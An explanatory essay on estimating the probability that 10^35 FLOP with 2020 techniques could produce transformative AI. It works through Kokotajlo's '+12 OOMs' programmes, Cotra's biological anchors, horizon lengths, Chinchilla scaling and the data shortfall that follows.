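# Estimating the chance of transformative AI under a fixed compute budget, route by route

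## What is being estimated, and in what units

Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate the chance that anyone could build a world-changing AI system with a fixed amount of computation, using only the techniques of a given year. The usual amount is 10^35 arithmetic operations, about a trillion times what went into the best-known large models of 2020, and the usual year is 2020. The exercise took this form in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a March 2021 post that the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote as part of a study of AI forecasts for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. He sketched five research programmes that could spend such a budget and put a high probability on success. Others have accepted the set-up but given lower probabilities.

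### Counting computation

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single step of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the data, and training compute is the total FLOP this takes. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Writers easily confuse the two because "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" look alike and some authors use either for the total. The V100, a common AI chip of the late 2010s, has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. At 30% of that peak, a realistic figure in a large training run, it performs about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP in a day.

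Developers do not always publish the total, so others have to reconstruct it. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, describes two methods in *Estimation*. One multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak rate and the share of the peak that the chips achieved. The other, which Epoch AI prefers where the details allow it, counts operations from the design of the model:

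training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each example. Running the example through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) has about 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) in training, so the formula gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. This leaves out the attention operation, which typically adds less than 10%. The other standard reference point is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Outsiders using the hardware method have estimated its training compute at 6 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, depending on whether they took DeepMind's "32 processors" per agent to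 mean single chips or whole boards. Kokotajlo rounds both systems to 10^23.

This rounding matters little because the argument is in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A threefold error in AlphaStar's total is about half an OOM. The budget of 10^35 FLOP is twelve OOMs above the two reference systems, which is the "+12 OOMs" in Kokotajlo's title.

Twelve OOMs is a large increase. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected the training compute of 123 milestone systems. On its fitted trend, training compute grew from about 3 × 10^4 FLOP in 1952 to 2 × 10^14 in 2010, a little under ten OOMs in 58 years. After 2010 it grew faster, doubling roughly every six months. Even so, the first model in Epoch AI's data with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out only in February 2025, and 10^35 is still a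 billion times more than that threshold.

Sevilla and colleagues name compute, data and better algorithms as drivers of progress in machine learning, and study compute because it is the easiest to quantify. Forecasters who want to hold one driver fixed tend to choose compute for the same reason. They then have to specify the state of the algorithms separately, with a condition such as "with the techniques of 2020".

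### What would count as success

Kokotajlo's target is transformative AI (TAI). The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky thought this left a lot to judgment and added a longer version, under which any one of three things is enough:

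- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a change of that size.
- AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages, as of 2016.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a change.

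Transformative AI need not think like a person or do everything a person can. Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than "artificial general intelligence" so that it could include a system that was superhuman in a few important sciences and useless elsewhere. But the impact required is very large. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complains that most readers take the definition to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business writing, which is far smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the original industrial revolution was much larger than the changes from the Black Death or either world war.

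Joe Carlsmith, whose reply to Kokotajlo supplies one of the main competing estimates, uses a different target. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) defines an APS system (APS-AI here) by three properties. It has advanced capabilities, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. It plans as an agent, using a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards objectives. It is also strategically aware, meaning that its model covers the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the real-world environment. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans but is not strategically aware, because its model covers only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not an APS system either, unless it writes the plan to pursue an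 objective of its own.

TAI and APS-AI overlap, but neither category contains the other. TAI is defined by its effects and APS-AI by the properties of the system. Carlsmith remarks that transformation is the result he wants to forecast, so it cannot also serve as the cause. An automated design tool that let small states build terrible new weapons might be transformative without containing an agent. Some APS-AI, meanwhile, may not be transformative, because Carlsmith deliberately set his threshold low enough to include some systems that would not be very threatening by themselves. A probability for APS-AI and a probability for TAI are therefore estimates of slightly different things, even at the same budget, and this may explain part of any gap between them.

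### The 2021 hypothetical

Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine that in 2016 a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer on Earth 10^12 times faster. An edit to the post extends the improvement to memory, bandwidth and all the other ingredients of computing. The deep learning boom then happens as it did in reality, but with 10^12 times as much compute. DeepMind and OpenAI use 10^35 FLOP instead of the 10^23 they used for AlphaStar and GPT-3, ordinary academic projects use 10^32 instead of 10^20, and a student's laptop is a trillion times more powerful.

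Two questions follow. What could AI projects build in this world? And how likely is it that transformative AI appears by the end of 2020? Kokotajlo's own answers to the question about building are five programmes:

- OmegaStar: a game-playing system like AlphaStar but ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain, which learns from tens of thousands of video games and from text, images and video.
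- Amp(GPT-7): a vastly larger successor to GPT-3, inside a scheme that splits a big task into a great many calls to the model.
- Crystal Nights: a simulated world in which intelligent creatures evolve. The name comes from a short story.
- Skunkworks: automated engineering, in which a program generates designs, tests them in detailed simulations and improves on the best.
- Neuromorph: a simulated brain that starts from a scan of a real one, with a search over the details that the scan leaves out.

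The list is meant to inform the probability. Kokotajlo put his at 90% and asked doubters to explain how all five could fail. He also asked readers to ignore side effects of the story, such as the possibility that people with such fast machines might never bother to invent modern methods of parallel computing.

### Why fix the budget and not the technology

Forecasters more often pick a technology, such as a machine as capable as a human brain, and ask how much compute it would need. A reviewer in the comments on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that this tacitly assumes the technology is a sensible use of the resources it takes. The same resources might allow an easier way to get the same result, or a better version of the technology, and forecasters are much more likely to notice this if they fix the resources first and then ask what could be done with them.

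Let C_i be the training compute that route i needs to produce transformative AI with the ideas of 2020, and let it be infinite if the route cannot work. One success is enough, so the relevant quantity is C, the smallest of the C_i. Kokotajlo wants the probability that C ≤ 10^35. An estimate for a single route gives only an upper limit on C. For example, Kokotajlo quotes an estimate of about 10^41 FLOP for a full rerun of biological evolution. That is a million times over budget, but 10^35 could still be enough, because some other route, or a version of evolution with shortcuts, may need less compute. The probability that C ≤ 10^35 is also one point on a compute requirement distribution, the spread of probability over possible values of C. This distribution is the main input to Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, the forecasting model that Kokotajlo was answering.

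It also matters that the compute budget is finite. Kokotajlo assumes that unlimited compute would be enough, since one could search through possible designs until something worked. People who argue over whether AI can come from "just throwing more compute at the problem" are therefore arguing over how much compute is needed, and 10^35 FLOP gives them a specific amount to disagree about.

The reversal has a weakness, though, because it is much easier to describe an enormous training run than to say what it would produce. When the same reviewer pressed him on this, Kokotajlo agreed that he had mostly described how the systems would be trained and left readers to judge whether the results would be transformative. He said this was mainly for lack of space and time. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, accepted that 10^35 FLOP could very likely build something impressive but did not see how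 OmegaStar or GPT-7 would transform anything. A reader could therefore accept every compute estimate in the post and still be unsure whether the systems would be transformative.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether 10^35 FLOP is enough in principle depends only on the value of C, not on who would run the training or whether anyone ever will.

In the fairy story, the question is literally whether people would succeed within five years, by the end of 2020. Kokotajlo treats this as a way of asking whether the compute budget is sufficient with the ideas of 2020, but the answers to the two questions can differ. Researchers might fail despite an ample budget because they spend the five years on the wrong designs or on fixing faults. Or they might succeed even though the ideas of 2020 fall short, because five years of experiments on trillion-fold faster machines turn up better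 ones. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, made a similar point in the comments. He said that much compute would be useful for automating the search for new learning algorithms, which he thought was probably more productive than training bigger networks. An estimate that counts such discoveries will be higher than one that holds the techniques fixed. The system that sets off the transition has to exist by the end of 2020, but a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution need not be over by then.

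The hypothetical has no bearing on when anyone will have such a budget, as Kokotajlo had to explain more than once. When Abram Demski, another commenter, asked how a revised estimate of the growth of AI compute changed the argument, Kokotajlo replied that it was irrelevant, because the post was about how much compute is needed, not how fast the world will get there. *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a critique by other members of the forum, had also assumed that the argument depended on reaching +12 OOMs within a short time. Kokotajlo answered that he did not expect to get there "or anywhere close, anytime soon". The number is meant for thinking about what smaller, more realistic budgets might do. The reviewers granted that they had partly misread him, but still doubted that anything follows for the smaller budgets.

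The energy objection rests on the same confusion. One commenter on the original post applied Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information, and concluded that 10^35 FLOP would take 10,000 times the yearly electricity production of the United States. Vasco Grilo later redid the calculation with about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit and a million erased bits per FLOP, and got 8 × 10^13 kilowatt-hours, or 2.8 times the electricity the world generated in 2022.

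Grilo's figure is for computers at the physical limit, and real ones are far from it. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) reports that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours. At the same energy per operation, 10^35 FLOP would consume the world's 2022 electricity output for about 14,000 years. Kokotajlo did not contest the physics. He replied "Either that, or magic" to the suggestion that one would need a quantum computer or a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures the whole output of a star). The objection is a strong reason to think that nobody will run such a training programme in the near future, but it does not change the value of C.

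## Where the budget of 10^35 FLOP comes from

A budget of 10^35 FLOP is close to the middle of the best-known estimate of how much compute transformative AI would need. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made that estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a draft dated July 2020 and usually called the biological anchors report. She asked how many FLOP it would take to train a single transformative model with 2020 architectures and algorithms, if researchers had about two to five years to work out the details. By "transformative" she meant a model that makes economic growth ten times faster. If one had existed in 2020, the economy would have doubled by about 2024.

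No theory gives this number directly, so Cotra started from biological quantities that people can roughly estimate, such as the computation a brain performs in a second or a lifetime, and adjusted them for the differences between evolved and engineered systems. These starting points, called "anchors", differ by many orders of magnitude, which is why the result is a probability distribution.

Assuming a single model is a simplification. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, notes that Cotra thought an ecosystem of interacting AI projects might be the more likely path. She used the single training run as an upper bound on the compute needed, found other reasons to see it as a lower bound, and settled on it as a central estimate.

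### From a brain to a training run

Three of Cotra's hypotheses, which carry most of the weight, assume that a transformative model would be an ordinary neural network somewhat larger than a human brain. They share one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is a second's worth of experience at human speed. P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points it needs in training. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each data point.

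The calculation starts with Cotra's central estimate that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s. She assumes that engineers in 2020 would do somewhat worse than natural selection and adds one order of magnitude, so F is about 10^16 FLOP/s.

Cotra next estimates the number of parameters. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She expects that processing between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second would be enough, judging by how fast people speak, read and react and how often synapses fire. A model with F = 10^16 would then have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centres her distribution on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

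The amount of data follows from a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier models. Cotra's has an exponent α of about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points. She gives K and α their own probability distributions, and no single calculation reproduces her medians exactly, but about 10^14 data points comes close. Multiplying this by F gives 10^30 FLOP per second of horizon length.

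The last step is to multiply by the horizon length itself. Cotra divides the plausible values into three ranges, each a thousandfold wide:

| Range | Middle value | 10^30 × middle value | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 3 × 10^31 | 10^31 |
| Medium: 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long: 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 3 × 10^37 | 10^38 |

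The brain, the model and the scaling law are the same in every row. Almost all of the spread from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP comes from the horizon length, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty.

### Horizon length

The horizon length is the average amount of experience a model must process in training before we can tell whether a small change to its parameters made it better or worse. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the discussion of horizons in AI forecasting back to Cotra's report. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback on every word, so its horizon is about one second. If a model writes a novel before anyone grades it, the horizon could be years.

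The horizon can be shorter than the task. A match of the strategy game Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system learned to play well with a horizon of only about two minutes. It was so good at fast combat that it could win with mediocre long-term strategy.

Cotra argued for long horizons on the grounds that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, since it would either replace workers in arbitrary jobs or do cutting-edge research. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, is far less efficient. AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. A model might instead acquire a better learning process during training, which researchers call meta-learning, but each data point would then be a complete attempt to master something new. Evolution selected animals for learning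 ability over generations that lasted months or years, so Cotra used that range as the default horizon.

She also listed ways around this. People can reward actions they expect to turn out well, without waiting for the outcome. They can also split a long piece of reasoning into short steps that a model learns separately. Some long-range behaviour is also simple enough to learn from very few examples, like the rule "keep going left" in a game where the hard part is learning to walk.

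How much these shortcuts save depends on the mix of skills. In one of Cotra's toy models, a fraction q of the training data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills with a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes with q = 0.8 and 4.4 years with q = 0.2, which makes the compute requirement about 150,000 times larger. Cotra found that differences in people's intuitions about this mix explained much of their disagreement about when transformative AI would arrive.

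By 2020 nobody had demonstrated meta-learning of skills that take people hours to acquire. Cotra did not count this as evidence that it was impossible, because even a modest demonstration would have been expensive. She estimated that training a model smaller than a mouse brain to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person, with a horizon of one hour, would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million.

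### The other hypotheses and the weights

Cotra added three more anchors and left room for the possibility that all of them are too low.

| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, seconds to minutes per data point | 10^31 | 20% |
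| Genome | Brain-sized computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, hours to days per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, months to years per data point | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

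The lifetime anchor multiplies 10^15 FLOP/s by a billion seconds, which gives 10^24 FLOP, only ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar. Cotra raised the median by three orders of magnitude, to 10^27 FLOP, partly because existing models needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. Even with the higher median, the hypothesis implied a sizeable chance that some company could already have trained a transformative model for a modest sum. Because no company had, Cotra assigned zero probability below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probabilities between 10^23 and 10^27. This moved the lifetime median to about 10^28 FLOP and hardly affected the hypotheses that require more compute.

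The genome anchor is based on the size of the human genome, about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, because evolution searched over genomes rather than directly over brains. If a model needed only that many parameters, it would need far less data, even with a horizon of years. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a compact architecture. She also noted that mice and humans have genomes of nearly the same size. On the genome hypothesis, her model that learns video games would therefore have cost only two or three million dollars, but various attempts at this kind of learning had failed, which counted against the hypothesis.

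Cotra set the weights by working down from the largest compute requirement. She thought it 90% likely that evolution's total of 10^41 FLOP (calculated in a later section) or less would be enough, since AlphaStar had reached a high level of play with less computation than evolution performed in a second. She thought it 80% likely that the long-horizon requirement or less would be enough. Within that 80%, she gave the most weight to medium horizons because the shortcuts seemed more likely to shorten the default horizon a few hundredfold than a few hundred thousandfold. These weights are judgments, and Cotra wrote that she could see how someone might put the 80% closer to one third.

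### Why 10^35 comes out near 50%

The final distribution is a weighted mixture. With C again standing for the compute requirement, the probability that a budget B is enough is

P(C ≤ B) = Σ w_i F_i(B)

where w_i is the weight of hypothesis i and F_i(B) is the probability of a requirement of at most B if that hypothesis is right. For "none of these", F_i(B) is zero at any budget considered here.

The lifetime, short-horizon and genome hypotheses have medians well below B = 10^35 and together contribute up to 35 percentage points. The medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 is only slightly below the budget, so a little over half of that hypothesis's 30% counts, adding about 15 points. The total is about 50%.

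This leaves out the tails, but they roughly cancel. If 15% of the probability within the three hypotheses that require the least compute lies above 10^35 FLOP, that removes about five percentage points. If 20% of the probability within the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses lies below 10^35 FLOP, that adds five back.

The result depends more on the weights than on the tails. If we follow Cotra's remark and assign a total probability of only one third to the long-horizon requirement or anything smaller, shrinking the weights of the five hypotheses in proportion, the probability at 10^35 falls to a little over 20%. Dropping every hypothesis except medium horizons leaves it just above 50%. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, makes the same point about the whole forecast: the anchors requiring the least and the most compute offset each other, and a brain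 with a horizon of hours to days is near the average. Alexander could not tell whether this was good design or luck.

The weights sum to one because the hypotheses are rival accounts of a single quantity, C. If the medium-horizon account is right, the short-horizon account is wrong. Kokotajlo's five programmes are separate attempts, and several could succeed in the same world, so adding a sixth can only raise the chance of success. Adding a hypothesis to Cotra's mixture takes weight from the others, which lowers the probability at 10^35 FLOP if the new hypothesis implies a high C.

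The two lists also don't match item by item. Cotra's hypotheses are about amounts of compute, so any training run whose compute falls squarely within a hypothesis's range counts in its favour, whatever the design. A simulated brain that worked at 10^34 FLOP would count for medium horizons even if its training involved no horizon of that kind. Kokotajlo's 90% and Cotra's 50% are therefore estimates of nearly the same probability, and the gap between them is a real disagreement about C.

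### Cotra's later revisions

In her report, Cotra gave transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, with a median around 2050. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) raised that chance to 35% and moved the median to 2040. Part of the change came from prices and investment, which affect when a budget becomes affordable but not how large it has to be. The rest of the change directly concerns C.

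Her main change was to require less of a transformative model. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, above all scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research itself, since the faster progress would soon produce systems that could do the rest. Programming also suits short horizons, because code is plentiful and a computer can check much of it immediately. The ability to learn new skills efficiently, her main reason for expecting long horizons, might therefore arrive after the first transformative systems. She also gave explicit weight to a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of one second instead of the 32 seconds at the middle of her short range. These changes shift probability towards lower compute requirements, so the chance that 10^35 FLOP is enough should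 be above the original 50%.

One revision, however, raised the compute requirement. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that, for the best use of compute, data should grow in proportion to parameters rather than to their 0.8 power, as the old rule had it. For a model of 3 × 10^14 parameters, about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, the old rule multiplies GPT-3's data by roughly 390 and the new one by 1,700. By this comparison, the requirement rises by a factor of four to five, a little over half an order of magnitude. Cotra judged the reasons for shorter timelines to be much stronger overall.

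### Objections to anchoring on the brain

One commenter on the update asked how the Chinchilla revision could raise the estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI, when Chinchilla had shown how to get better models from the same compute. Chinchilla can raise the estimate only if the size of the model is fixed in advance. If the target is a level of performance, a better training recipe reduces the compute needed to reach it. Cotra's method fixes the size by reference to the brain, and the commenter thought this relied too heavily on a shaky analogy.

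Another commenter argued that the brain might be a poor guide to network size. An animal can double its training data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, and both have serious drawbacks. Brains may therefore have evolved to be large for the amount they learn, and a smaller network with more data might match them. Someone replied that total compute, size multiplied by training time, predicts ability better than either factor alone. A small network could catch up through longer training, but it would still learn new things more slowly, and fast learning is much of what people mean by intelligence. If that is right, shrinking the model saves less compute than it seems to.

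A more basic doubt is whether matching the brain's computation has anything to do with matching its abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, objects that this link is an undemonstrated assumption of Cotra's model. It adds that modest changes to the biological estimates can move the forecast by decades, and that no one has systematically replicated the model. Cotra had offered one rough check. Her framework implied that the AI models of 2020 should be less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and she saw no obvious conflict with the facts. The check is weak because nobody knows how well a mouse could perform tasks such as writing if evolution had selected for them.

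The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. According to Astral Codex Ten, he distrusted the anchors and expected a paradigm change that no smooth measure of algorithmic progress could capture. He compared this to the aeroplane, which no amount of extra resources would have produced a few years before people knew how to build one. Alexander replies that no such change had come by 2026 and that the scaling laws had mostly held. He attributes the forecast's error mainly to underestimated algorithmic progress, which affects the date but not the compute required with 2020 techniques. Yudkowsky's objection is also weaker against a fixed-budget estimate than against a forecast of dates, because a later discovery would not change C.

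A project would also need data and training environments, which Cotra's distribution assumes exist. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky called her forecast the most informative he knew of, but he warned that it might be prohibitively difficult to give a model enormous numbers of tries at the key task. Cotra's assumption matters most for long horizons, where each data point might be a year of simulated work. Someone who doubts that such environments are feasible should read her 50% as the chance that the compute is enough, not the chance that a project with that compute would succeed.

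The horizon length may be the weakest part of the estimate. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by an Epoch AI researcher, tentatively concludes that it can't be used in practice to estimate the compute requirement, because it is hard to measure and techniques such as starting with easy tasks save an unknown amount of compute. Since the horizon length accounts for nearly all of the spread between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, this leaves the weights on the three ranges mostly a matter of judgment.

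### Later models that reuse the estimate

Despite these doubts, researchers have continued to use the distribution. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 10^36.5 FLOP as the compute needed to train a system able to do every task in the economy. This is described as a rough central estimate from Cotra's report, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. The same paper cites a median of 10^36 FLOP from Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how AI could speed up AI research.

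These figures do not independently support Cotra's. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that both Davidson's model and GATE determine the training requirement by the same method as the biological anchors report. GATE also uses different units from Cotra. She counted FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while GATE counts effective FLOP, each equivalent to one physical FLOP with 2025 software. In his retrospective, Alexander uses Epoch AI's figure that algorithms become three times more efficient each year. At that rate, five years of progress multiply efficiency by about 240, so GATE's 10^36.5 corresponds to almost 10^39 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Automating every task is a harder target than Cotra's, which may justify a higher number, but GATE does not give this as a reason for its choice.

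## Scaling up multimodal models and combining many calls to them

Amp(GPT-7) is the closest of Kokotajlo's five programmes to what AI companies went on to do. It uses many calls to a successor of GPT-3 that is trained on audio and video as well as text. "Amp" stands for amplification, the idea that well-organised calls can together achieve what no single call could. Carlsmith gave this route about a 35% chance of success at 10^35 FLOP.

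### The design and its cost

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, GPT-7 has 10^17 parameters and learns from 10^17 data points. Both numbers are between five and six OOMs above GPT-3's. The usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per data point gives the training cost:

6 × 10^17 × 10^17 = 6 × 10^34 FLOP

Kokotajlo rounds this to 10^34, but it is more than half of the budget.

Users then build a library of functions. Some are prompts that make the model do one small job, such as splitting a vague question into precise ones, drafting a plan, or scoring a text from 0 to 10 for accuracy. Others search the web or fine-tune a new copy of the model (train it further on chosen data). The engineers also fine-tune GPT-7 on the library so that it learns to use the functions and write new ones.

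Functions can call other functions. For example, a function that writes articles could call one that checks facts, which might split the article into paragraphs, extract the factual claims, write a search query for each claim and compare the results with it. Kokotajlo calls a large structure of this kind a bureaucracy. The most ambitious would be an agent that takes in news, leaves notes for its future self, and makes and carries out plans in a continuous loop, with its goals written in a text file.

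Nobody knows in advance which bureaucracy will work, so the last step is a search. The project runs 50,000 of them for 10^8 calls each, which is about three years at one call per second. It keeps the best, varies them, and repeats this for 50,000 generations. Kokotajlo's sum is:

50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 calls × 6 × 10^17 FLOP per call = 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP

Including training, this is about twice the budget. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a comment, found two mistakes in the estimate. The search runs the model without training it, which takes two FLOP per parameter, not six. This reduces the search to 5 × 10^34 FLOP and the total to 1.1 × 10^35, almost exactly on budget.

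The other, more serious mistake is that the calculation counts only one token per call. A call that reads a paragraph and answers a question about it uses hundreds, and a function built from other functions uses all of their tokens. At 1,000 tokens per call, the search would take 5 × 10^37 FLOP, or 500 times the budget. The 4 × 10^34 FLOP left after training would be enough for about two million three-year runs, for example 1,400 bureaucracies in each of 1,400 generations.

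It is hard to tell how much this matters, because nobody knows how many runs would be enough. In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist pointed out that the same search was already possible with GPT-3. A budget equal to GPT-3's training compute would allow selection among about 1,600 bureaucracies for about 1,600 generations, with each run lasting a subjective day, or 100,000 calls. (The review also gives 10,000 calls, but only 100,000 matches the budget.) At 1,000 tokens per call, the same budget covers fewer than 100 bureaucracies over fewer than 100 generations, which is still a real experiment, but nobody had run it. Nostalgebraist asked what 1,600 generations would be too few for, if they are too few, and why 50,000 would be enough.

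Kokotajlo replied that the scheme combines the strengths of neural networks with those of traditional software. The scheme might also fail with GPT-3 but succeed with a better model, because errors compound across calls. If each call is right 90% of the time, a chain of 50 calls is right about once in 200 attempts. At 99.9% per call, the chain is right 95% of the time. A search over bureaucracies could therefore achieve almost nothing below some level of reliability and a great deal above it. But this doesn't establish where that level is, or whether GPT-7 would reach it.

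### Dividing the budget between size and data

GPT-7 has one data point per parameter because Kokotajlo followed the practice of 2020, when developers mostly spent extra compute on larger models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla study, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues showed that this was wasteful. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and looked for the size that gave the lowest error at each level of compute. They found that model size and data should grow about equally as compute increases. Under the older rule, ten times the compute should go to a model 5.5 times larger with only 1.8 times as much data. Cotra's update took the new finding into account.

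DeepMind tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches it. At that ratio, a model with N parameters trains on D = 20N tokens, which takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. Using all 10^35 FLOP for training then gives about 3 × 10^16 parameters and 6 × 10^17 tokens. This model is about a third the size of Kokotajlo's GPT-7 and needs six times as much data.

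This is a very long extrapolation, since Chinchilla used a little under 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Two of the study's three methods imply that model size and data should grow at almost exactly the same rate. The third has data growing slightly faster, with exponents of 0.54 for data and 0.46 for size. Over eleven OOMs, this difference changes the answer to about 10^16 parameters and 1.6 × 10^18 tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by researchers at Epoch AI, supports equal growth and cites work in which better data lowers the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters.

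Amplification is a reason to make the model even smaller. Developers often train a model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model takes less compute to run, even though this makes training less efficient. Amp(GPT-7) uses about as much compute to run the model as to train it, so the same approach would suit it well, but it would need even more data.

### How much data exists

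The Compute Fairy speeds up chips, memory and networks but adds no data to the internet. Epoch AI estimates that latency, the delay as signals pass through a model and between chips, would cap training runs on modern hardware at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, because a larger model needs more steps that have to happen one after another. In Kokotajlo's story the machines are a trillion times faster in this respect too, which removes the cap but not the shortage of data.

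*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much data there is, converting images and video into an equivalent number of text tokens. The last column of the table compares each stock of data with the 6 × 10^17 tokens that the 20-to-1 rule requires at 10^35 FLOP.

| Stock | Tokens | Shortfall at 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Usable public text, after filtering and repetition | 4 × 10^14 | about 1,400 times |
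| Indexed web, unfiltered | 5.1 × 10^14 | about 1,100 times |
| Whole web, including pages outside search indexes | 3.1 × 10^15 | about 190 times |
| Video | 1.35 × 10^15 | about 430 times |
| Images | 3 × 10^14 | about 1,900 times |
| Whole web, video and images together | 4.75 × 10^15 | about 120 times |

The first row already includes two adjustments. Villalobos and colleagues judged that only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is worth training on. They also assumed that training on the same text several times is worth up to five times as much data as training on it once. Even if a project used the whole web and all images and video without filtering, and got the full fivefold gain from repetition, it would have about 2.4 × 10^16 tokens, a twenty-fifth of what the rule requires and a quarter of what Kokotajlo assumed.

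In *Will scaling work?*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023), an invented sceptic gives a much larger shortfall, saying that a model trained with 10^35 FLOP would need 100,000 times more data than we seem to have. This implies a stock of about 6 × 10^12 tokens, which is close to the size of the largest training sets of the time (around 10^13) but far smaller than the web, so the factor of 1,400 is the better estimate for text.

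What would the shortage cost? Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the added loss from having too few parameters and too little data, and their sum is the excess loss. The fitted values are about E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The excess loss is about 0.31 for a model with GPT-3's size and data, mostly from the data term, and about 0.008 for GPT-7 as Kokotajlo specified it.

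If data stops at 4 × 10^14 tokens, the 20-to-1 rule uses only 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and the excess loss is 0.046. Using the full 10^35 FLOP, two million times as much compute, to train a larger model on the same data lowers the excess loss to 0.034. So without new data, the last six OOMs of the budget help very little by this route.

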